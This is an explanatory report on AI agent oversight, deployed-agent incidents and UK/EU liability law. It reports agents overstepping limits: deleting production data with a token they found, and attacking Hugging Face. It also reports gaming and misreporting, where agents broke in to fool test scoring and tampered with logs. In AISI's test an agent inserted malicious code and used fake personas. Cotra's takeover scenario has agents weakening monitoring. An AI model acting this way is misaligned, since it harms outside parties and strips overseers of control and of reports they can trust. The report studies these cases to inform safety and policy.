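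Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents, which relied on people keeping some control, so they are challenging their own preferred approach. The 2026 paper cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, in which seeing the system's answer first pulls a person's own judgement towards it. Over time, people who rarely do a task themselves may also lose the expertise to judge whether an agent has done it well.

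They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may make agents' reports more confident and easier to skim, even if nobody intends it, and people may then examine them even less. This is a prediction, and the paper does not show it happening in a deployed agent.

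One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves its user to judge a page, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. This is a good answer about people's attention, but the evidence of lasting damage to their skills is weaker. Much of it comes from self-reports and from studies of other tools, including an early study that found less brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays.

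Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. The survey of developers gives this some support. Those who inspected a line-by-line comparison of changes were less likely to wave through several of the riskiest types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. They also propose that supervisors take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the job without an agent, and that employers stop rewarding them for the volume they approve. People may dislike some of these measures, since early evidence suggests that users prefer systems that don't make them stop and think.

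### Checking that approval is real

A company can require a person to approve every important action, and keep a complete log of approvals, without anyone reading the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft open for comment, proposes a way for banks and their regulators to tell whether people actually read the requests they approve. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

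A bank would write a profile for each agent it deploys, covering the agent's autonomy, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. An agent that sorts alerts about possible money laundering might be allowed to read case files and recommend a decision, but not to close a case or contact a customer. The profile would expire after a fixed period, or sooner if the bank changed something important, such as the agent's model or permissions. It would also state whether the bank had only described the agent, had tested it, or had an independent assessor test it.

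The profiles use their own autonomy scale, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Hsu and colleagues would place an agent at T2 only if its records showed that reviewers were exercising judgement. An agent whose reviewers approved everything by reflex would count as T3, even if its software required a click for every action.

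The paper lists several kinds of evidence that approval is real:

- how long reviewers take over each decision
- how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes
- whether the request shows them what the action would affect and what would follow
- how good their decisions are when someone re-examines a sample
- how many deliberately planted errors they catch

A low rejection rate alone doesn't establish whether a person is reviewing an agent's proposals carefully. If the agent is right 99.9% of the time, a perfect reviewer rejects about one proposal in 1,000, and a reviewer who never reads anything rejects none. Over a few hundred proposals, both would usually approve everything. Time spent can mislead too, since a person can leave a request open without reading it.

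Planted errors are more informative because the bank knows the right answer. It inserts a wrong but harmless proposal, which the software blocks if the reviewer approves it. If reviewers caught 45 of 50, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 78% and 97%, above the two-thirds the invented fleet needed. Planted errors would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert, since mistakes would be less rare. But they would have to resemble real errors, because reviewers who learned to recognise the planted ones might catch all of them and still miss the real ones.

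The method also has drawbacks for employees. Recording how long people take over decisions is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the results to punish someone for being overloaded. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows what scores should separate real approval from reflex, or whether the way people respond to planted errors predicts how they handle unusual cases in real work. The proposal is useful mainly because it requires a bank to demonstrate that human approval is real. It also allows that a well-contained T4 agent, which works without approval but has a tested way to stop safely, may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention.

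### Which decisions to keep for people

Some companies seem to have become less willing to remove human approval. The technology news site VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents whose organisations deployed autonomous agents allowed some such changes or were working towards allowing them within a year, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

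The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group, and August's included more people with the final say over buying AI. The share fell even further among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger number in August doesn't explain the overall fall. But a drop this large in one month could partly reflect who happened to answer. The headline figure also includes the 24% that were still working towards allowing unreviewed changes, as well as the 32% that already allowed them. The survey is reasonable evidence of caution among VentureBeat's audience that summer, but not of a lasting change across businesses.

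Those respondents had reason to be cautious. Among organisations that tested agents and other AI features before release, 61% said that at least one that passed had caused a failure in the past year that customers noticed. Keeping a person in the process will help only if that person can find what the tests missed, and the experiment with dangerous commands suggests this is unlikely when there are dozens of requests to review.

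Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, and wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. This position serves Anthropic's interests because it sells agents, but the company's evidence on routine approval supports the position. It is also compatible with the six security agencies' advice to require approval for high-impact actions, because both would focus people's attention on fewer decisions.

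Good limits on an agent further reduce the number of decisions people have to make. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned more reliable work, and 59% asked for firmer boundaries on the agent's actions, a clearer view of them, or a way to undo mistakes. If a developer can restore yesterday's version of a file with one command, nobody needs to approve each edit in advance.

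If the invented fleet required approval only for irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample, people would have to review 8,000 requests a day. If each of the 10,000 agents had its own user, a typical user would see fewer than one a day and could reasonably spend several minutes on it. If one company supervised the whole fleet and allowed two minutes per request, it would need about 33 full-time reviewers, each handling about 240 requests a day. That is far more than 50, the number after which the testers caught only one dangerous command in 20. The company would therefore need more reviewers, shorter shifts and planted errors to check whether reviewers were catching dangerous requests.

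## What harm deployed agents have done

AI agents in ordinary use have deleted databases, run up bills and sent money they shouldn't have. In most publicly known cases, the damage was limited to one company or one person's files, and victims often recovered some or all of what they lost. The more alarming incidents happened during tests, when agents attacked people and organisations that had no part in the testing.

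### Three failures in ordinary use

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent found that a login credential didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live customer data and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

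Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced those rules.

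The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) puts the recovery two days after the deletion. The damage was therefore an outage and a great deal of manual work, much less than Crane had feared.

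PocketOS was also lucky in how the agent deleted the data. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased a database with a different command asked for the same kind of recovery. Someone replied that these were "two very different scenarios" and that Railway had a snapshot to recover PocketOS's data from because the agent had deleted a whole volume.

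Much of the coverage concerned the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, written when Crane asked for an explanation. A language model produces such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not reflect what caused the action. The token, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups are better evidence because other people can check them.

There is much less evidence for the second case. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The developer has since deleted the post. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was repairing software for analysing stock options and did most of the work successfully. While rebuilding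 a testing environment, it mistook links to other folders for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's version history beyond repair, and the developer had no remote backup.

The third and least damaging case comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, which in August 2026 described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and then couldn't reverse the change. The agency calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

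| | PocketOS | The 48,218 files | The gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Guessed that a deletion would affect only the staging copy | Mistook links for ordinary folders | Pursued the booking by a route the user hadn't approved |
| Permission that let it matter | A token with far more authority than its owner knew | Access to live files from a test environment | Power to change other customers' places |
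| Missing check | Confirmation or a delay before deletion | A check on where the links led | Approval before a change that affected someone else |
| Damage | An outage and days of manual work | Files and version history | A stranger's place on a waiting list |

In each case, a simple measure outside the model would have prevented the damage or made it easy to undo. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software. The developer needed a copy on another machine, and the gym's system should have rejected the changes.

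The gym customer, who hadn't chosen to use the agent and couldn't supervise it, is the clearest example of harm to an outsider. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that people review an agent's actions, particularly where other users may be affected, but here the reviewer is the person who benefits from the booking.

### Two attacks during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. It intended them to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack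 on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Journalists had at first reported that the agents broke in to steal answers. Hugging Face reported that the agents reached internal datasets and credentials, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

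OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, although the investigators write that they noted any removals that mattered to their conclusions. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The broad account is probably sound, but the exact counts are less certain.

On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the second attack in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. In ten attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept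 it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the test didn't resemble a product on sale. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI said in August that it couldn't tell how far the agent had believed the situation was fictional. In October, it reported that it had replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the attack rate.

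Other developers had similar incidents that summer, so one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One of these incidents went undetected for months. A Meta model breached an outside company during a test, and a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI left its test environment to look up answers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

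### How the attacks differ from ordinary errors

The PocketOS agent guessed wrong and did all its damage with a single request. In the two tests, agents pursued a goal for days and looked for ways around whatever stopped them. Agents joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognised it was outside their tasks. Some tried to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small alterations. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

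Supervision may give less protection if an agent is working around its supervisors. The formula for expected harm includes the share of errors that supervisors catch. A misread date is equally easy to catch whatever the agent is trying to achieve, but supervisors may catch the fewest errors where the most is at stake if the agent is trying to evade them. Staged autonomy and accident investigations also depend on accurate records of what an agent did.

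In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, compares the attack with publicly known cheating from six months earlier, when single agents edited tests to make them pass. Cotra thinks the attack is "more than 50% of the way" from that cheating "to full-blown AI takeover". The next step would be a group of agents that keeps running secretly inside an AI company, which Cotra expects frontier agents to be capable of within six months. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as they arrived. As the company handed more work to its agents, the group could come to control the development of later systems, when governments might depend on them.

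This is a personal forecast, and nobody can measure how close a takeover is. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying hard to hide from people. Their narrow aim is only partly reassuring, because it still led hundreds of them to attack another company. The strongest link to catastrophic risk is that agents cooperated, persisted and tampered with records without anyone telling them to. More capable agents that behaved the same way could do far more damage, whatever their aim.

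The first step is also easy to reproduce. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, put 70 agents running on a small model in separate environments and made the task impossible for half of them. When the agents' settings mentioned a shared message board, 11 of the 35 with impossible tasks posted requests for help. None of the 70 did so when the settings didn't mention it. In another version, 39 of 50 agents posted despite a rule against messaging other agents. No agent received help, because the agents that could have given it never opened the board. The experiment therefore reproduced the first contact between agents but not an attack.

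### What the counts show

Wang and colleagues also give the most useful account of ordinary incidents, because they checked each report against the most detailed source they could find. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They corrected 76 of the reports, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model, and found two that the sources contradicted outright. One of the two had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

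Of the 199 incidents that met the criteria after checking, 72 caused real harm outside tests and demonstrations. In 62 of the 72, nobody had attacked the agent. It was carrying out its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

Researchers used prompt injection in 76 of the 89 attacks they demonstrated on real products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused real harm involved it. Public evidence therefore suggests that ordinary mistakes have so far done more damage than prompt injection. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since a victim of prompt injection might never discover the cause.

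*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records from public sources. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 user reports on GitHub about coding tools.

| Study | Cases | What they include | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 199 | Verified incidents, demonstrations and tests | 72 caused real harm, 62 of them without an attacker |
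| Kumar and colleagues | 336 | Records in which a generative AI agent acted | 81 caused real harm |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 | Confirmed safety failures of coding tools | 170 involved data loss, and 326 rated high or critical |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count some incidents more than once. Their definitions also differ. Al Hasan and Biswas include cases where an agent makes unsupported claims about its work, while Wang and colleagues count only cases where an agent used a tool to take an action that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

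Security companies also publish counts. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 "alarming" cases that involved no attacker, but Cyera sells products to protect companies' data from such failures, so it has a reason to count generously. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer also sells security for agents, but they attach a source and a quotation to every record, so outsiders can check their total.

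Kumar and colleagues found too little information to analyse whether the damage was reversible, so it is hard to say how much of it people repaired. The impression that most damage is recoverable comes from well-known cases like PocketOS, where reporters followed up on the outcome.

### Whether current agents repeat the mistakes

Many of the incidents involved models that developers have since replaced. To test newer ones, Wang and colleagues built 108 offline simulations of 96 incidents and ran five current models in them. Nearly all the simulations had a matching control without the hazard blamed in the original report.

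One simulation copied an incident from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In the simulation, the agent had to fix a bug in a program whose tests used the live database, so running the tests to check the fix would erase real records. Current models erased the records in about half of the sessions, but erased nothing in the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

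Across all the simulations, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. This is strong evidence that current agents still fall into the same traps. The 18% to 33% range is not an overall accident rate, because all of those runs contained a trap and most real tasks presumably don't.

Some mistakes seem to disappear as models improve. Of the 51 simulations in which none of the five models caused harm, 23 led older or weaker models to cause harm without any change to the simulation. One of these recreated a mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency. On 63 of the simulations, a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

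Warnings reduced harm more than a better model did. When the software added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for one of them. When it only restated the rule, most of the harm remained. This suggests that the agents often failed to notice the danger, and that a deployer who knows about a hazard can do a lot to prevent harm from it.

Requiring the user's confirmation prevented all the harm in the simulations that tested it, but the simulated user was a program that approved only what the task called for. Real people would probably act more like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let most of the dangerous commands through.

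### Why nobody knows the rate

Calculating how often agents cause harm requires the number of harmful incidents and the number of agent actions that could have caused harm, and nobody has either number. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how often people report them, how widely people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. If reporting or use increases, the count can rise even as agents become safer.

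In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the monthly average. The table shows what that increase would imply about incidents per use under different invented assumptions.

| | Use of agents tripled | Use of agents grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| People reported the same share of incidents | 2.4 times as many incidents per use | 29% fewer |
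| People reported twice the share | 18% more | 64% fewer |

All four combinations are plausible, and they support opposite conclusions. The catalogue also includes incidents from developers' own tests, which attracted much more attention in 2026.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what someone reported publicly or submitted voluntarily. Incidents that cause embarrassment or slow, easily overlooked losses are the most likely to be missing. In one case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a small system on a cloud service, and it chose an expensive database meant for large companies. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400, for something that should have cost about $30. The mistake would not have made the news, and a large company might never have noticed the charge.

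Dramatic cases, by contrast, are overreported. Crane's post about PocketOS had more than 6.8 million views within days. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Databases that rely on the media also overrepresent incidents at large companies in English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

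Changes in attention also distort trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to AInauten's *Immer mehr Vorfälle, in denen AI der Kontrolle entgleitet*, the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects users' complaints on the social network X, counted more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total. But OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack that same month, which may have made people more willing to post about their own agents.

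Percentages within a database can mislead too. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants that leave most decisions to the user. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the assistant records are flaws that researchers reported before anyone got hurt. Among the actual attacks and accidents in the registry, 30 of the 33 involving fully autonomous agents caused harm, as did six of the seven involving assistants. These rates are similar, but seven cases are too few to prove that autonomy has no effect.

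Companies that deploy agents could produce much better figures from their own records. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends that they log near misses (failures that someone caught before they did damage) and share audit data with researchers. Combined with the total number of actions, these logs would give a real error rate and show how many errors supervision catches. METR has asked AI developers to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

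### How each view reads the record

Supporters of wide deployment can argue that, as they expected, agents made mistakes, most of the damage stayed local, and people fixed the weaknesses. Within about a week, Railway changed how it handles deletions, which benefits every customer, including those who have never used an agent. Seventy-two publicly known cases of real harm in 22 months also seem few for such a widely used technology.

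That number offers little reassurance because nobody knows how many cases are missing. The benefits and the harm also went to different people. PocketOS saved time by using a Cursor agent, but rental companies that had no say in that decision spent their Saturday searching for bookings. The record supports deploying agents and learning from their mistakes when the deployer can restore what an agent breaks, but much less so when outsiders bear the loss.

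Supporters of adding autonomy in steps can point to agents that had more access than they needed. The PocketOS agent could delete live data while doing a job that didn't require it. Wang and colleagues advise keeping credentials for live systems out of an agent's reach. Limiting access is the best-supported practical lesson from the ordinary incidents, because the same mistakes would have done little harm if the agents had had narrower permissions.

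The PocketOS case also shows a weakness in this approach. Crane believed the agent was working in a staging environment, so it seemed to be at an early, safe stage, but he didn't know what the token could do. Stages protect a company only if it knows what its agent can reach, so it has to check by trying the forbidden actions on a copy of the system. Even careful testing isn't safe by itself, since OpenAI and AISI were both testing agents when the attacks happened.

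People who would withhold high autonomy or slow deployment give more weight to the two attacks than to all the deleted files. They can argue that many small accidents are poor evidence about the risk of rare disasters, and that the Hugging Face attack and the one in AISI's test are the kind of warning one would expect before a major disaster. The attacks are good evidence that agents can do such things without being told to. They are weaker evidence about deployed products, because AISI's agents ran without their usual filters and many of OpenAI's had impossible tasks. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

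The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't settle the disagreement. In the refund example, 300 correct drafts were fairly good evidence of an error rate below one in 100. A similar calculation for catastrophes would need the number of actions agents have taken, which nobody knows. It would also assume that future agents resemble past ones, but less capable agents took most of the actions so far.

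## Whether existing rules are enough for AI agents

Britain has no law specifically for AI agents. Whether it needs one depends on whether existing rules for shops, banks and personal data give companies enough reason to prevent harm and give victims someone to claim compensation from. Britain is a good test case because four of its regulators have publicly weighed the benefits and risks of agents.

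### What four British regulators expect

Four UK regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. In March 2026 the forum published a foresight paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, which finds opportunities and risks in the combination of rapid scaling, technical limits and growing autonomy. The forum offered the paper as a basis for debate, not as policy.

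In the paper, the expected gains for consumers are mostly in "life admin". An agent could compare prices, watch for better deals and fill in the forms for changing supplier, which would particularly help disabled people and people with limited English. Some businesses already use agents for similar work. The insurer Allianz, for example, has seven working together on claims for spoiled food. However, the paper's productivity figures are for AI assistants rather than agents. Customer support staff with an assistant resolved about 14% to 15% more issues an hour, and civil servants in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot reported saving 26 minutes a day.

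Two of the risks come from delegation. An agent can compare products, accept a contract, pay and share the buyer's details almost at once, so the buyer never experiences these as separate decisions. The regulators call this "action bundling". With the second risk, "choice outsourcing", people stop shopping around because the agent does it for them, and companies start competing to be chosen by the agent instead of by the customer.

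In March, the regulators thought most agents in use needed close supervision, and they described systems that start and coordinate work by themselves as still mostly theoretical. This view was probably already out of date, since Staufer and colleagues had found browser agents on the market that users couldn't interrupt during a task.

In one of the paper's examples, a large retailer's AI assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and issues refunds. If the assistant decides who gets credit, data protection law may require meaningful human involvement. If it recommends store credit or insurance, the retailer may need the FCA's authorisation. If it searches other shops' websites, it may count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, and the retailer would then have to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content. Consumer law applies to the assistant's refunds and contract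 terms, and competition law applies to any coordination with rivals over prices.

Existing law therefore covers much of what an agent does. On 30 October the regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for individual consumers. They wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it" (quoted in KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*).

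A letter to ministers that the DRCF (2026) published on 16 November was sharper in tone. Some developers had approached the regulators early, but engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", according to a passage Loosemore (2026) quotes in *Latest Agentic Score*. KBY Technologies, summarising other outlets' accounts of the letter, reports that companies must deal with the risks of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations before launch. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers keep their own duties to customers who use an agent.

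Eight days later, Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain. The ICO, CMA and FCA issued statements within hours, according to Faisal's *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (2026). The FCA set out its expectations for technology companies and social media platforms as well as banks in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). A company can't escape financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider, according to The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). Whether the rules apply depends on what its agent does, such as giving financial advice or providing payment services.

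The letter also exposes a weakness in British law, which rarely makes a company ask a regulator before it releases an agent, except for activities that need authorisation, such as arranging loans. The regulators can investigate afterwards, but before a launch they depend heavily on companies choosing to talk to them.

### Who answers for a faulty purchase

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy a fridge no wider than 55 centimetres for under £400. A retailer's page correctly lists a fridge as 60 centimetres wide, but the agent misreads the width and buys the fridge for £380.

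The quickest remedy is against the retailer, although it did nothing wrong. Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a customer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery and get the price back, but may have to pay for the return, perhaps £40. This right does not cover flights, so if the agent had booked a flight to Lisbon on the wrong day, the customer could lose the whole fare.

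The customer would have to claim the £40 from the company that provides the agent. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 sets minimum standards for services and digital content, but which standard applies depends on the contract and on what the company supplies. If the agent is a service, the company must use reasonable care and skill in providing it. A company whose agent gets 99% of purchases right might argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody else's agent does better. If the agent is digital content, it must be of satisfactory quality however careful the company was, but this standard mainly protects people who paid for the content, so users of a free agent have less protection.

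The answer changes with the cause of the mistake:

| What went wrong | Who probably answers | Main law |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a correct page | The agent's provider, though the retailer must usually accept a return | Consumer Rights Act 2015, Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 |
| The retailer's page gave the wrong width | The retailer | Consumer Rights Act 2015 |
| The retailer's own AI assistant gave the wrong width | The retailer, even if another company built the assistant | Consumer Rights Act 2015, Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |
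| The provider favoured a shop that paid it a hidden commission | The agent's provider | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |
| The agent arranged a loan for the fridge without the necessary authorisation | The agent's provider, and perhaps the lender | Financial services law |
| The agent gave the customer's details to companies that didn't need them | Whoever decided why and how to use the data | UK data protection law |

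The law is clearest when a business uses an agent to deal with its own customers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), as first published in March, states that a business is responsible for its agent just as it is for an employee, even if someone else designed the agent. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the company may have to compensate customers. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

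The CMA also expects a person with appropriate experience to review the agent's work regularly. In one of its examples, an agent that processes refunds overlooks the shop's extended returns policy. The business should notice this and quickly correct the agent's instructions, so that customers aren't wrongly refused refunds.

The rules are less settled for payments. A bank must generally refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. But a customer might give an agent their card, and a planted instruction might then make the agent send £380 to a fraudster, which the customer never agreed to. Under the rules, a payment is either authorised or not, while a customer who lets software decide has only partly approved it.

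The CMA gives the example of a personal agent that negotiates offers, changes suppliers and makes purchases. According to the law firm Ashurst, the safeguards the CMA recommends include accepting liability for the agent's actions, disclosing important information clearly, and requiring the customer's confirmation. Someone confirming the purchase of a single fridge will probably check more carefully than the testers who let dangerous commands through in Anthropic's experiment, especially if the request shows the width. But confirmation can also shift the blame to customers, who will find it harder to claim that the provider should pay if they clicked "yes" under a line reading "60 cm".

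### Several companies behind one agent

One company may train the model, a second build the agent, a third supply its tools and a fourth sell the fridge. The DRCF's foresight paper calls the resulting confusion the "many hands" problem. Each company controls part of the system, and a customer may not know which one to complain to.

Data protection law faces a similar difficulty because it distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. SCL's *When AI Acts* warns that telling them apart becomes much harder when different companies supply an agent's model, tools and data. The companies can agree on roles in their contracts, but the agent may then use a data source that none of them anticipated.

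Even where the law makes one company liable, a different company may be the only one that can fix the fault. Suppose a model update makes the refund agents of 100 shops misread dates. Each shop has to compensate its own customers, but only the developer can repair the model. If the developer's standard contract limits its liability to the fees each shop paid, the shops bear most of the cost, and small shops have little power to negotiate a better contract.

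Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considers this a general fault in British AI law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, it objects that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers. It calls the law as a whole "patchy and confused", because many regulators deal with some AI harms but nobody coordinates them. The committee wants an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations would give developers duties of due diligence, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

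Much of the harm the committee describes comes from other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners. Its point about liability still applies to agents, perhaps more strongly, since an agent usually involves more suppliers. The DRCF can coordinate its four members, but it isn't a regulator that customers can complain to.

Product liability is the obvious way to hold developers directly responsible. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers pay for injuries and some property damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. The Act was written with physical goods in mind, but the Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation open until 14 January 2027, proposes that product liability cover software and AI systems, and that people be compensated for destroyed or corrupted data.

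The Law Commission also proposes a presumption of defect for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The claimant would normally have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. With an agent, this might mean explaining why a language model deleted a folder, which even its developer may be unable to do. Under the presumption, a court could assume that the agent was defective unless the producer proved otherwise.

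These changes would help someone whose agent erased years of family photographs. They would do little for the owner of the wrong fridge, who lost only money, and probably little for the car rental companies in the PocketOS case, because the regime protects consumers rather than businesses. In October, the government also promised to consult on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*), but the consultation won't begin until 2027.

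### How far the EU's AI Act covers agents

The EU adopted a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. Its definition of an AI system includes systems with varying levels of autonomy, so the Act covers agents, although it has no separate category for them.

Most of its demanding rules depend on what a system is for. AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, for example, counts as high-risk, and its provider must design it to keep logs and allow effective human oversight. A shopping agent generally doesn't count as high-risk, even at L5 and with access to the user's card. The same model might therefore face strict rules when it ranks a travel company's job applicants but very few when it spends the company's customers' money. This approach works for a product with a single use, but a general-purpose agent's use can change with each instruction.

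The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. These duties cover the companies that British consumer law tends not to cover, but they apply to the model rather than the agent built on it.

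Another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, may matter more to victims seeking compensation because it counts software as a product. Member states are due to apply it from 9 December 2026. If it works well, that will be useful evidence for the Law Commission, whose proposals are similar.

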